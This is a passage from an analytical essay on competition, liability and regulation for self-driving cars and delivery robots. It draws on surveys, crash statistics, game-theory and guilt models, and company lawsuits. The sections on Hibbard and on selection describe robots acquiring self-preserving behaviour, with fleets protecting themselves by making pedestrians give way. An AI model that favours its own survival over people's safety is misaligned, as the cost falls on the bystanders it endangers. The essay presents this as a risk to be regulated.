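The strength of this pressure depends on whether buyers can tell which car favours them and on how many companies there are. If the difference lies in a few numbers deep in the software, a maker gains more by seeming protective than by being so. To see the effect of the number of companies, suppose a maker with a share *s* of all cars switches its whole fleet to self-protection. Each of its customers gains *b* but also bears extra risk *sc* from the maker's other cars, where *c* is the extra risk if every car switched. The net gain is *b* − *sc*. With *b* = 2 and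 *c* = 4, a maker with 10% of the market improves its customers' safety by 1.6, while a maker with 60% makes them worse off by 0.4 because most of the added risk falls on its own customers.

A dominant company thus has some reason to restrain its own machines, while many small companies don't. But this reason applies only to harm to the company's customers. A pedestrian who isn't a customer is as exposed to a monopolist's robots as to anyone else's.

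Competition can also make robots dangerous even when no buyer wants a selfish one. Pereira's *The Carousel of Ethical Machinery* describes how firms that develop AI products set safety aside because it takes money and time and would let competitors reach the market first. A firm that spends six more months teaching its robots to recognise white canes may lose the supermarket contracts to a rival. The rival's robots put blind pedestrians at risk because they haven't been tested enough, not because they contain a rule that favours their maker. Pereira therefore wants an independent public regulator, and cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which happened after the American aviation authority had delegated quality checks to Boeing.

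### Who is outside the bargain?

Gogoll and Müller take a contractarian approach, justifying a rule by showing that people would agree to it for their own reasons. Each owner gives up self-protection in return for all the others doing the same. A person who never rides in a car has nothing to give up. They would be safer if cars minimised harm to everybody, but the owners don't need their agreement. The owners could strike a bargain that suits themselves better, in which cars minimise harm only to people in cars.

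In a footnote, Gogoll and Müller ask whether "all people affected" should include pedestrians or only motorised road users, and leave the question open. Mutual advantage alone would protect pedestrians only to the extent that owners and their families also walk. Someone who never rides has to appeal to fairness: owners shouldn't, for their own benefit, endanger people who get nothing in return and can't easily avoid the danger. This is arguably a stronger claim than the owners have against one another. It also doesn't depend on *c* being greater than *b*, since the nine-to-one cars seem unfair even though they kill no more people in total.

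Owners don't all gain from the bargain either. When a heavy car hits a light one, the people in the light car are usually hurt more. Suppose self-protection by others adds 1 to the risk of a heavy car's owner and 7 to that of a light car's owner, while their own self-protection lowers each owner's risk by 2. If half the cars are heavy, the average *c* is still 4. But when everyone is self-protective, the heavy car's owner has a risk of 9 and the light car's owner has a risk of 15. A law that brings both to 10 helps owners on average but makes the heavy car's owner slightly worse off.

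A rule that counts lives will also tend to favour a car carrying a family of five over one carrying a lone commuter. Gogoll and Müller consider whether people might pay others to ride with them for safety, though they think it highly unlikely.

A contractarian can reply that people should judge the rule without knowing which car they will own or how many passengers they will carry. They would then probably choose the lower average risk. This is a respectable argument, but it again appeals to fairness. Actual owners of heavy cars know what they own, and the law is not in their interest.

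### A limit or a single setting?

Even where the dilemma is real, the law need not require the same setting in every car. The damage comes from *c*, the risk a car pushes onto others, so a law could limit that risk and leave the rest to owners. If everyone chose a mild form of self-protection with *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.6, each owner's risk would be 10.1, compared with 10 under the harm-minimising setting and 12 under strong self-protection. A law that banned only the strong form would therefore secure nearly all the benefit. It would also let an owner choose a car that takes *more* of the danger on itself than the law requires, which a single mandatory setting would forbid.

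A single setting is easier to inspect and lets other road users know what to expect, but these reasons for having one are separate from the prisoner's dilemma.

The difference matters for Bracanović's main objection. He accepts that a mandatory harm-minimising setting would save more lives than the alternatives, but he still rejects it. He compares it with the "survival lottery", a thought experiment by the philosopher John Harris in which a computer randomly picks a healthy person, whom doctors kill so that their organs can save two or more patients. People would be horrified by a well-run lottery even if it improved everyone's chances of survival, as it might, so improving everyone's chances can't be enough to justify a rule.

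This is a serious objection to a law that tells a car whom to kill, but a much weaker one to a limit on self-protection. A rule that cars must leave cyclists a certain amount of room stops owners from shifting the danger their own cars create onto other people, without choosing a victim. Bracanović also thinks a mandatory setting would cause widespread fear and distress, but he offers no evidence about how people would react and says he isn't trying to settle that psychological question.

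His own proposal is to have no ethics settings, so that cars contain no rule for choosing one life over another. That would remove the most disturbing choices from software but not the competition, because a maker could still make its passengers a little safer, and a cyclist less safe, by changing the car's following distance or passing gap.

### Can robots restrain one another?

People often behave decently without a law requiring it, partly because they meet the same people again and partly because they feel guilty. Guilt is hard to explain in evolutionary terms because, as *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) points out, it leads people to accept punishment and make reparations, which puts them at an immediate disadvantage. If guilt can still survive among selfish competitors, perhaps makers could build something similar into robots and rely less on legislation.

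*Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2017) tests this with a mathematical model of 100 agents. Pairs of agents play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, an agent can cooperate, which means it loses 1 point and its partner gains 2, or defect, which changes neither score. Agents tend to copy others with higher scores, and occasionally one switches strategy at random.

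Guilt in this model is a price. After defecting, a guilt-prone agent deducts points from its own score, as a person might by apologising or doing penance. The partner receives nothing. Two of the five strategies always cooperate, so guilt never arises for them. The other three are:

- The plain defector always defects and never pays for it.
- The unrepentant defector pays after each defection and carries on defecting.
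- The self-correcting agent defects once, pays, and cooperates from then on.

Everything depends on whether an agent feels guilty towards everyone or only towards partners who cooperate or show guilt themselves. With a guilt price of 1.1 points, the model's payoffs give these totals after ten rounds:

| Pair | Guilt towards everyone | Guilt only towards partners who cooperate or show guilt |
|---|---|---|
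| Two plain defectors | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Two self-correcting agents | 7.9 and 7.9 | 7.9 and 7.9 |
| Self-correcting agent and plain defector | −10.1 and 18 | 0 and 0 |

In the first version, a plain defector earns more from a self-correcting agent than two self-correcting agents earn from each other, so others copy the defector. Plain defectors took over the population completely at every guilt penalty shown (0.5, 1.1 and 10). In the second version, plain defectors can no longer exploit anybody. At a penalty of 1.1, the population consisted of self-correcting agents 67% of the time and of plain defectors 30% of the time.

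The price also has to be right. For self-correcting agents to hold their own against both kinds of defector, the price γ must satisfy

*b* < γ < (Ω − 1)(*c* − *b*)

where Ω is the number of rounds, *b* is what an agent saves by defecting, and *c* is what its partner loses. (The paper uses *b* and *c* the other way round.) Here that means a price between 1 and 9. If guilt is cheaper than 1, the unrepentant defector can treat it as a small fee for exploiting others. If it costs more than 9, one payment wipes out everything that nine rounds of cooperation bring. The range that works well is narrower still. Self-correcting agents were the most common type only at prices between about 1.0 and 1.5, though this widened to between 1.0 and 5.0 when cooperation gave the partner four times what it cost.

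*Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (2023) reports an exception in structured populations, where an agent deals only with certain others. Even guilt that ignores the partner's attitude can survive there, because guilt-prone agents form clusters that protect them from exploiters. Robots that work together in one hospital might resemble such a cluster more than cars on a motorway do.

For robots, "guilt" could be a simple mechanism. Pereira and colleagues mention a design for military robots in which each wrongful lethal action raises a number, and once the number reaches a threshold, the robot can't use lethal force again. A pavement robot could slow itself down for an hour after forcing someone into the road. *Guilt for nonhumans* argues that an agent known to be prone to guilt makes more trustworthy promises, so the mechanism might even help sales if outsiders could verify it.

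But the model gives little reason to expect restraint to spread by itself on public streets. If its rivals' robots never give way, a maker whose robots give way to everyone is in the position of the agent with −10.1 points. Robots that give way only to considerate partners would do better against rivals, but this is a bad rule for dealing with people. A pedestrian who barges past a robot still deserves protection, and so does a child who doesn't know how to behave around one.

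The model's reliance on repeated encounters is an even bigger problem. If two parties meet only once, Ω is 1 and the upper limit on γ falls to zero, so no value of γ works. Most cars and pedestrians are strangers who will never knowingly meet again. A legal penalty doesn't depend on repetition. If every agent were penalized by more than *b* each time it defected, defecting wouldn't be worthwhile even in a single encounter, and no agent could gain by being the one without guilt. The law would still have to catch most offenders, whereas the model's guilt-prone agents detect their own defections.

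### Self-interest in the machine itself

None of this requires a robot to favour its own survival, but Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin, was worried about machines that might. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, he observes that natural selection has necessarily made humans and other animals selfish, whereas designers can choose what a machine values. He concludes that intelligent machines should have no values in their own interest. This rules out making even self-preservation, as in Asimov's third law, a goal in its own right.

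Hibbard expects some self-interested behaviour to appear anyway. A machine that aims to make people happy will learn to improve its own predictions, because better predictions help it make them happy. He thinks this is safe because the machine still puts human interests above its own. But that depends on whose interests it serves, since a delivery robot that protects itself may be serving only its owner.

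Hibbard doesn't expect companies to exclude selfish values voluntarily. He writes that corporations will want machines that maximise profit and will argue strenuously for the right to design them as they think best. He wants governments to regulate machine values as they regulate cars, food and household chemicals. Carmakers and chemical companies remain quite profitable despite compulsory safety equipment and bans on certain substances. The prisoner's dilemma helps to explain this. A maker that adds costly safety equipment alone may lose customers to cheaper rivals, but a rule that binds every maker removes that advantage.

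The same reasoning applies between countries, since a firm in a country without the rule could undercut everyone else. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) therefore calls for international treaties, along with public research money to help regulated developers out-compete outlaw ones. He presents this as a middle way between banning intelligent machines and leaving them unregulated. He also warns that special interests usually determine policy on matters the public isn't following, so regulation could end up serving the companies it was meant to restrain.

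Hibbard was writing about machines far more intelligent than people, and he wants much more from them than a minimum standard. They should love all humans, with human happiness as the measure of success. *Magical Categories* attacks his early plan to teach machines to recognise happy faces and voices and then build the result in as their deepest values. Other critics suggested that such a machine might manufacture huge numbers of smiling dolls. Hibbard answered that a superintelligent machine would be better than we are at telling people from dolls. It probably would be, but it could still have a goal that counts smiling dolls as well as happy people. His standard would also be hard to apply to a pavement robot, because an inspector can't test whether it loves people.

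Selection can make robots self-interested even if nobody designs them to be. Three conditions are enough: versions of the software differ in how well they protect the robot, the difference affects how long a robot lasts or how much it earns, and somebody copies the versions that do best. The robots don't have to reproduce or want anything, since the company does the copying.

Imagine a delivery company that tests two versions of its robot. The first moves to the edge of the pavement to let people pass and occasionally tips over the kerb, so its repairs cost, say, $900 per robot per year. The second stays in the middle and makes people go round, and its repairs cost $400. If the two earn the same, a manager who looks only at the accounts will install the second version everywhere. The whole fleet will then protect itself by making pedestrians give way, although no engineer wrote a rule about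 survival and the manager may not know that the two versions treat pedestrians differently.

Selection can also make robots more considerate. Breeders have made dogs friendlier to people by choosing which ones to breed, and a company that lost contracts whenever its robots annoyed the neighbours would similarly favour more considerate software. The outcome depends on which costs the company has to pay. If the second version did an extra $800 of harm to pedestrians each year and the company had to pay for it, the first version would be $300 cheaper. The company would then copy the considerate robot, again without anyone deciding that robots ought to be considerate.

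## Is there evidence that the market works this way?

The most direct test would be to sell robots with an optional self-protective setting and count how many owners switch it on. None of the evidence discussed here comes from such a test. Instead, researchers have asked people which self-driving car they would buy, and economists have studied heavy vehicles, whose buyers can make themselves safer by putting others in danger. One carmaker's retraction and two lawsuits also give some idea of the pressures inside companies.

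### What people say they would buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, who devised the example of the two car companies, ran six online surveys between June and November 2015, with 1,928 participants in all. The participants all lived in the United States and came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, in this case 25 cents. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints the paper reporting these surveys, with explanatory notes.

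In the first survey, 182 people considered a self-driving car that must either kill ten pedestrians or sacrifice its one passenger. Most (76%) thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. They then rated how cars ought to be programmed, from 0 (protect the passenger no matter what) to 100 (minimise deaths), and the median answer was 85. Their median prediction for how companies would actually program the cars was lower, at 70, so they suspected that makers would favour passengers more than they should.

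In the second survey, only 23% thought a car should sacrifice its passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of people the car could save.

In the third survey, 259 people imagined themselves in the car, in some cases with a family member, and rated how likely they were to buy each kind. The median rating was 50 out of 100 for a car that would protect them even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians, and 19 for one that would sacrifice them and their relative to save the pedestrians. Even so, the people who pictured a relative beside them rated the sacrifice as more moral than not.

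The argument that competition makes cars selfish depends on buyers caring much more about themselves than about strangers, and these answers suggest that many do. Someone who prefers a car that kills ten pedestrians to save two passengers must give each pedestrian less than a fifth of the weight they give each passenger. In the example of Ana and Ben, an owner chose self-protection at any weight below a half.

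The fourth survey gave a milder result. Its 267 participants divided 100 points among several ways to program a car. The car that would kill its own passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but 33 as a car to buy. If purchases followed these answers, harm-minimising cars would lose some sales but still find buyers.

### Would the same people vote for a law?

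Gogoll and Müller's argument implies that owners should want a law requiring harm-minimising cars, even while they drive self-protective ones, but most participants didn't. In the fifth survey, 376 people rated whether the law should enforce such sacrifices, for human drivers and for self-driving cars. Average support stayed below the midpoint in every scenario. It was highest, between 33 and 46 out of 100, when a self-driving car could save ten people.

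The sixth survey asked 393 people how likely they would be to consider buying a car under such a law. The median likelihood was 21, compared with 59 without the law.

This is awkward for an argument based on what people would agree to. Perhaps the participants hadn't worked through the dilemma and would support the law once they had. Or they may have understood it and still not wanted the state to decide when their car should kill them, which is close to Bracanović's objection. We can't tell from the surveys which explanation is right. The surveys also covered only the sacrifice of passengers, and someone who rejects a law requiring that might still accept one that sets how much room a car must leave a cyclist.

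Bonnefon and colleagues worry that regulation could lead to more deaths by putting people off self-driving cars. Suppose, using invented figures, that these cars would prevent 30,000 deaths a year and that a harm-minimising setting would prevent another 300. If a law requiring that setting delayed the switch to self-driving cars by one year, the setting would take a century to make up for the lives lost. A legislature that wants to regulate rare dilemmas should therefore care a good deal about how buyers will react. Bonnefon and colleagues add that they measured opinion when the issue was very new to the public, and that those opinions may not last.

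The answers may not have predicted real purchases even in 2015. Mechanical Turk users don't necessarily represent the American population, and nobody in the surveys had to pay for a car. The scenarios also described deaths that were sure to happen, sometimes of the participant's own child, whereas a setting in a real car would change a small risk by a small amount. A buyer comparing two cars in a showroom may think mostly about the price. The surveys are good evidence that people are tempted to buy a self-protective car, but weaker evidence that they would act on it.

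### Mercedes says too much

In October 2016 a manager at Mercedes-Benz appeared to promise the car that the participants wanted for themselves. Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance and active safety, told *Car and Driver* magazine that if a self-driving car could save only one person with certainty, it should "save the one in the car".

His reason was uncertainty. Morris (2016) reported in *Fortune* that von Hugo thought crashes are so chaotic that a car should give priority to the lives it has most control over. A car could sacrifice itself to spare some pedestrians, but it couldn't predict what would happen to them afterwards. This is a more respectable reason than putting customers first, but in practice it would usually favour them too, because a car nearly always has better information about its passengers than about anyone outside. Uncertainty doesn't require that much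 favouritism. The Munich planner, for example, can give less weight to an uncertain danger to a pedestrian instead of ignoring it.

According to *Amoral Machines* (Casey, 2017), the interview appeared on 7 October and Daimler, the parent company, issued a correction on 18 October. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* prints the statement in full. Daimler claimed that the magazine had misquoted von Hugo, that it had never made a decision in favour of a vehicle's occupants, and that neither programmers nor machines were entitled to weigh the value of human lives. It added that choosing one person over another in this way would be illegal in Germany.

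Both statements were about future cars, so neither is evidence of what Mercedes has put in its software. They do show that a carmaker can face pressure from the public as well as from buyers. Jalopnik observes that a company looks bad either way, because favouring passengers sounds almost monstrous and favouring pedestrians means telling customers that their own car might kill them. The safest course is to say nothing, which keeps critics from objecting to the setting but also keeps buyers from choosing a car for it.

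Casey predicts instead that a profit-maximising firm will design its robots to minimise its legal liability, whatever its customers or moral philosophers would prefer. If a dead pedestrian costs the company more than an injured passenger, the car will protect the pedestrian. Daimler's appeal to German law fits this account fairly well. Casey thinks makers are as self-interested as Gogoll and Müller suppose, but that the law can make it in their interest to behave better, so citizens rather than engineers end up designing the morality of machines. This depends on the law making companies pay for the harm they do, which it mostly hasn't done with ordinary cars.

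### The market for heavy vehicles

Buying a heavy vehicle is probably the closest thing to choosing a self-protective setting. The vehicle gives its occupants some protection and endangers the people it hits, and economists have long described the result as an arms race.

*The "Arms Race" on American Roads* (White, 2004) compared the two effects for light trucks, which include pickups and sport utility vehicles (SUVs). For each fatal crash that the occupants of large vehicles avoided, there were at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involving other people. For every million light trucks that replaced cars, between 34 and 93 more car occupants, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists died each year. White's earlier working paper had a lower ratio of about 2.6 to 1, with 3,700 additional fatal crashes a year against 1,400 avoided. The ratio evidently depends on the method, but in both versions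 the external cost *c* is well above the private gain *b*.

People who buy trucks might also drive differently, which would make the trucks look more dangerous than they are. Anderson and Auffhammer (2011), in *Pounds that Kill*, dealt with this by looking only at what happens once two vehicles have collided. They used police records of fatal and non-fatal crashes from eight American states and worked out each vehicle's weight from its vehicle identification number. Being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds (about 450 kilograms) heavier raised the probability of a death in the struck vehicle by 47%, with the struck vehicle's own weight held constant. Light trucks were more dangerous even after allowing for their weight.

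They then checked whether aggressive drivers could explain the result. If drivers of heavy vehicles tended to have worse crashes, collisions between two heavy vehicles should cause more deaths than collisions between two light ones. But when the two vehicles weighed the same, the death rate was no different for heavy pairs than for light ones. The result also held within particular makes and models. If heavy vehicles also crash more often, as some of the earlier studies suggest, then 47% understates the danger.

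Anderson and Auffhammer think, however, that total deaths might change little when everybody buys a heavy vehicle, because much of the protection is relative. If Ana buys a truck, Ben is in more danger, but he can get much of his safety back by buying one too. Anderson and Auffhammer compare this to a stadium where everyone stands up, so nobody sees better and everyone is less comfortable. The main loss is the money that Ana and Ben spend on bigger vehicles and more fuel. The simple model in which each selfish owner adds a fixed risk to everyone else leaves out this relative protection, so it can overstate how many owners would die.

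People on foot can't protect themselves with a larger vehicle of their own. Robinson, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Do sports utility vehicles (SUVs) and light truck vehicles (LTVs) cause more severe injuries*, pooled earlier research on people hit while walking or cycling. The review covered 24 studies and 682,509 collisions, according to Cosmos. Pedestrians and cyclists were 44% more likely to die when hit by an SUV or light truck than when hit by an ordinary car. The increase was 82% for children and 130% for those under ten, according to Carey (2025), in *Young children 'twice as likely to die if hit by SUV'*. The people with the least say in the market therefore bear some of its largest risks, as one would expect if makers compete mainly to please owners.

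### When extra weight stops helping

More recent crashes give a more complicated picture. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, studied collisions between two vehicles, both one to four years old. IIHS's *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025) estimates what another 500 pounds does to each driver's risk. The figures are changes in driver deaths per million vehicles registered for a year:

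| 500 pounds added to | Its own driver | Driver of a car it collides with |
|---|---|---|
| Car under 4,000 lb | 17 fewer deaths | less than 1 more |
| SUV under 4,000 lb | 13 fewer | 1 more |
| Pickup under 4,000 lb | less than 1 fewer | 4 more |
| Car over 4,000 lb | 2 more | 2 more |
| SUV over 4,000 lb | less than 1 more | 2 more |
| Pickup over 4,000 lb | less than 1 fewer | 7 more |

The average vehicle in the sample weighed four thousand pounds. For a light car, *b* is 17 and *c* is less than 1, so there is no dilemma, and a law that stopped people from moving to a slightly heavier car would cause far more driver deaths than it prevented. For a heavy pickup, the owner gains almost nothing from added weight, and seven more drivers of other cars die. The harm done by moving to a heavier vehicle therefore depends on the weight the owner starts from.

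Cars over 4,000 pounds don't fit the selfish pattern, because the extra weight is associated with more deaths both in the car itself and in the other vehicle. Anyone who buys such a car for safety is mistaken, and accurate information might help more than a law would. But these estimates leave out pedestrians and compare vehicles whose owners may differ in other ways, so the small differences in the table are weak evidence.

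Most of the harm appears to come from the heaviest vehicles. SSTI's *The scramble for larger vehicles is putting more Americans’ lives in danger* (2024) reports an analysis by *The Economist* in which the heaviest 1% of SUVs and trucks caused more than a dozen deaths in other vehicles for every life they saved. According to CleanTechnica's account of the same analysis, if the heaviest tenth of American vehicles each lost about 1,000 pounds, deaths in crashes between vehicles would fall by 12%, or 2,300 a year, and the people in the heavy vehicles would be no less safe. This supports a limit on extreme self-protection much better than it supports requiring every car to weigh the same.

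### What weight can and can't tell us about robots

People buy big vehicles for many reasons besides safety, such as cargo room. Average weight has also fallen at times. Anderson and Auffhammer report that the average new American vehicle fell from 4,060 pounds in 1975 to 3,228 in 1980, probably because petrol became expensive and the government introduced a fuel economy standard. Weight would hardly have fallen by a fifth in five years if the wish for protection had been the main force in the market. It was back to its 1975 level by 2005, and WardsAuto gives a record average of 4,371 pounds for 2023 models.

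The fall in the 1970s offers only limited reassurance about robots. A heavier vehicle costs more to build and run, so its owner has some reason to limit its size. Changing a few settings in a car's planning software adds almost nothing to material or fuel costs, and the maker can update the whole fleet at once, so the temptation may be stronger than it is with vehicle weight. A dangerous setting would also be cheaper to fix, because a regulator could order a software update, whereas a heavy pickup stays heavy until somebody scraps it.

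Liability has done little to discourage heavy vehicles. Anderson and Auffhammer explain that drivers usually have to pay only when they were negligent, and buying a heavy truck isn't negligent. Even negligent drivers can rarely pay the full cost of a death. The US government valued a life at $5.8 million in its cost-benefit analyses, while most states required insurance of $25,000 or less for each person injured, less than 0.5% of that value. A company that makes or runs a large fleet of robots could often pay much more than a private driver, so Casey's prediction could prove more accurate for robots than it has for trucks.

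### When carmakers protected other people

Carmakers have sometimes made their vehicles safer for people outside them without being legally required to. For many years, the fronts of SUVs and pickups sat too high to meet an ordinary car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash, and tended to ride up over the bonnet instead. Beginning in 2009, under a voluntary commitment that IIHS helped broker, manufacturers redesigned the fronts of these vehicles to line up with cars. They also strengthened cars and added side airbags.

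The improvement was large. In 2011–16, when some of the older designs were still in the sample, a collision with an SUV of more than 5,000 pounds was 90% more likely to kill a car's occupants than a collision with another car. By 2017–22 the difference had fallen to 20%. *Crash incompatibility between cars, SUVs, and pickups in 2017-2022*, the study behind the IIHS figures, reports a smaller improvement for pickups, from 2.5 times the death rate of collisions between cars to 1.9 times. IIHS attributes most of the improvement to the redesign, though changes in weight also helped.

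Gogoll and Müller doubted that carmakers could keep to a shared standard without a law, but in this case carmakers apparently did. Gogoll and Müller, however, were considering a standard that customers dislike. Aligning the front of a truck with the front of a car doesn't obviously make the truck's occupants less safe, so no company had much to gain by secretly breaking the agreement. Harm-minimising software, by contrast, can expose owners to some extra risk, as the collective setting did in the simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues, and a rival could advertise a car without that risk.

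What happened to weight over the same years fits this explanation. The share of pickups over 4,000 pounds rose from 91% to 97%, although these are the vehicles for which extra weight does the most harm to others. Manufacturers fixed a danger that their customers had no reason to care about, and went on selling the heavy pickups that customers wanted. (Very heavy SUVs became less common, so the trend wasn't all in one direction.)

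Crash-test ratings could make competition favour safety, because buyers can compare scores and avoid companies whose cars do badly. But companies gain only from improving what the ratings measure. CleanTechnica, again drawing on *The Economist*, points out that the American government's rating body didn't propose to count the safety of pedestrians or people in other vehicles until 2023. Before then, a truck could presumably score well even if it was very dangerous to people outside it.

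A similar rating for self-driving cars might do harm if it scored only the safety of passengers, because it would help buyers find the most self-protective car and so strengthen the pressure that worries Gogoll and Müller. A rating that included pedestrians would let a manufacturer prove that its cars protect them too. Judging from the Bonnefon surveys, private buyers might not pay much for that, but a supermarket choosing a delivery company has to consider its reputation among pedestrians, and a city issuing permits has to consider its voters. Public ratings would therefore probably have more effect on delivery robots than on family cars.

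### Safety disputes inside companies

Pereira worried that firms in a race neglect safety because it takes time. The best-documented dispute of this kind at a robot maker involves Figure AI, an American developer of general-purpose humanoid robots. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims that the company dismissed several of his safety proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly, and that it fired him days after he raised concerns with its executives.

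In his complaint, quoted by Gizmodo, he alleges that when he arrived the company had "no formal safety procedures, incident-reporting systems, or risk-assessment processes for the robots". According to a summary by the law firm DDG, he also alleges that one model exerted far more force in tests than it takes to fracture an adult's skull, that a robot hit a refrigerator and narrowly missed an employee, and that the company removed a safety feature because of how it looked.

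Figure AI denies all this. Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls* reports that the company says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will discredit what it calls his falsehoods in court. Gruendel's allegations come from a lawsuit in which he is seeking damages, and are not a court's findings.

If Gruendel's allegations are true, they support Pereira's account better than Gogoll and Müller's. No customer had asked for a robot that could break a skull, and the people closest to the danger were the company's own staff. But Gruendel also says that the company wanted a safety plan to show two prospective investors, then "gutted" it in the same month that it closed a large investment round. This complicates the effect of competition because, on his account, investors gave the company a reason to take safety seriously, but only while they were deciding whether to invest.

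A similar case concerns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, a former engineer there, sued in a California state court in June 2026. He says the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was to present his concerns about its chatbot, Grok, to its leaders. According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe*, he also alleges that xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly. Neither xAI nor its parent company, SpaceX, had commented when the article appeared.

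Grok is a chatbot, so the case bears on robots only indirectly. But some robots now run on large AI models, and a robot maker that buys a rushed model may also get its faults. In his complaint, Kim also blames one executive more than the market. He says Ba flouted Musk's directives on safety testing, and that Musk eventually had to intervene. Competition may have made Ba impatient, but people at the same company apparently disagreed about how much risk to take, even though they faced the same rivals.

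Two lawsuits can't show how common such conduct is. Disputes that end in court attract reporters, while a company that delays a robot to make it safer may never make the news. Even if both men prove everything they allege, they will have shown only that some companies under pressure cut corners on safety, not that competition forces every company to.

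## What is the case for leaving the rules to manufacturers and owners?

Even if competition sometimes leads manufacturers to build selfish robots, a law could make things worse. Legislators might require a design that engineers already know is dangerous, or require cars to sacrifice passengers for a principle that many of those passengers reject. Supporters of leaving the rules to manufacturers and owners argue that manufacturers know their machines best, that the threat of lawsuits already restrains them, that owners are entitled to decide about their own lives, and that a market suits a society whose members disagree about morality.

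### Who knows the machine best?

In 2012, California passed a law authorising self-driving cars. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had until the start of 2015 to write the rules for public use, but had still not issued them by November 2015. *Google antsy as California slow on self-driving car rules* (Pritchard, 2015) describes the DMV as an agency "geared to administering driving tests and registering cars" that had to decide how safe a robot should be. Google had much more information to work from. It simulated more than 3 million miles of driving every day, studied which parts might fail, and had covered nearly 1.3 million miles in self-driving mode on public roads.

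Google wanted manufacturers to certify the safety of their own cars. Consumer Watchdog's *How Do We Know Driverless Cars Are Safe?* reports that Ron Medford, who represented Google at DMV workshops, said a company's readiness to submit a car for a test drive was "kind of the proof that it's ready". Representatives of Chrysler and Volkswagen also supported self-certification.

Google had some reason to fear early rules. In December 2015 California's DMV published a draft that required a licensed driver in every car, ready to take control. Robohub's *California's new DMV regulations may kill the state's robocar lead* (2015) explains that Google's research had led the company to believe that switching between software and a human driver is dangerous. If Google was right, the draft would have banned the safer design, in which the car never hands control to a person.

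But it was only a draft, and by March 2017 the DMV was proposing to allow cars with no driver, so the mistake, if it was one, didn't last. Google also had an alternative to California. In the summer of 2015, before the draft appeared, it had extended its road tests to Texas, where the law didn't forbid cars without a steering wheel or pedals.

The DMV also failed to devise an independent safety test. It considered requiring an outside tester to put each company's cars through a demonstration. Associated Press' *Regulators get input—sort of—on self-driving car rollout* (2016) reports that an alliance of carmakers opposed this. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017) explains that the department gave up the idea because it couldn't write pass/fail criteria for every tester to use. This is probably the best evidence for the manufacturers' side, since a regulator that can't say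 what counts as passing is poorly placed to set the test. The result still troubled law professor Ryan Calo, who said in Stanford CIS's *California's Finally Ready for Truly Driverless Cars* that self-certification is like telling the DMV, "believe me, I'm an excellent driver".

Knowing about a danger doesn't guarantee that a company will fix it. According to Consumer Watchdog's article, a General Motors engineer approved a faulty ignition switch in 2002, although the supplier had said it didn't meet specifications. The switch could turn off while the car was moving and disable the power steering, power brakes and airbags. General Motors closed an inquiry in 2005 because no solution was "an acceptable business case", and didn't recall the cars until 2014. (The federal regulator doesn't come out of this well either. It received its first complaint in 2003 and repeatedly decided that it had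 too little evidence to investigate.)

In a 2015 Los Angeles Times opinion piece, *Will your driverless car kill you so others may live?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel made an objection that applies even to an honest company. He argued that how a car steers in a risky situation is a moral decision, so programming it is "an act of applied ethics". Engineers may be able to calculate that scraping a parked truck carries a 5% chance of injuring the passengers, but they can't determine from engineering alone whether the car should accept that risk to avoid killing a pedestrian.

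Schwitzgebel thinks minimum moral standards for autonomous robots should be set collectively. He thinks a rule that a self-driving car must always protect its passengers, whatever the harm to others, is too selfish. But he also thinks a rule can demand too much of passengers, for example by making them risk their lives for a motorcyclist who speeds recklessly round a bend. He wants passengers and the public to be able to see and assess these choices.

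American carmakers already certify their own vehicles as meeting safety standards written by the federal government. According to Schwitzgebel, Google wanted to certify its own cars too, but it also wanted the DMV not to insist on specific functional safety standards. Google would then have chosen the standards as well as judged whether its cars met them. Manufacturers' greater knowledge is a good reason to let them run tests and choose how to meet a standard, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much danger a pedestrian should face.

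California's rules of April 2026 roughly divide the work between the manufacturer, which supplies the safety evidence, and a public body, which decides whether it is good enough. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the manufacturer must describe its safety case, meaning its evidence and argument that the car is safe enough, and that the DMV reviews it, possibly with outside experts.

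### Can lawsuits do the work of a rule?

A company that pays for the harm its robots do has a reason to make them careful, even if it doesn't care about ethics. Casey, who predicts that firms will program robots to minimise liability, takes this idea from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. Holmes wrote in 1897 that a "bad man" who cares nothing for ethical rules will still want to avoid paying damages or going to prison. Casey argues that if damages are high enough, a bad robot will have as much reason as a good one to behave well.

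Suppose that a delivery robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of seriously injuring a pedestrian, and that such an injury does $1 million worth of harm. The expected harm is then $1,000 per robot per year. Slowing down near people would remove the risk but cost the company $600 a year in lost deliveries. (All of these figures are invented.) The company will slow the robot down if

*p* × *r* × *A* > *B*

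where *p* is the probability of an injury, *r* is the chance that the victim sues and wins, *A* is the average award and *B* is the cost of slowing down.

| What happens after injuries | Expected legal cost per robot | Does the company slow it down? |
|---|---|---|
| Every victim recovers the full $1 million | $1,000 | Yes |
| Every victim wins, but courts award only $400,000 | $400 | No |
| Every victim sues, but half can't prove the robot was at fault | $500 | No |
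| Two-thirds of victims never sue | $333 | No |
| 80% sue, 80% of those win, and courts award 80% of the harm | $512 | No |

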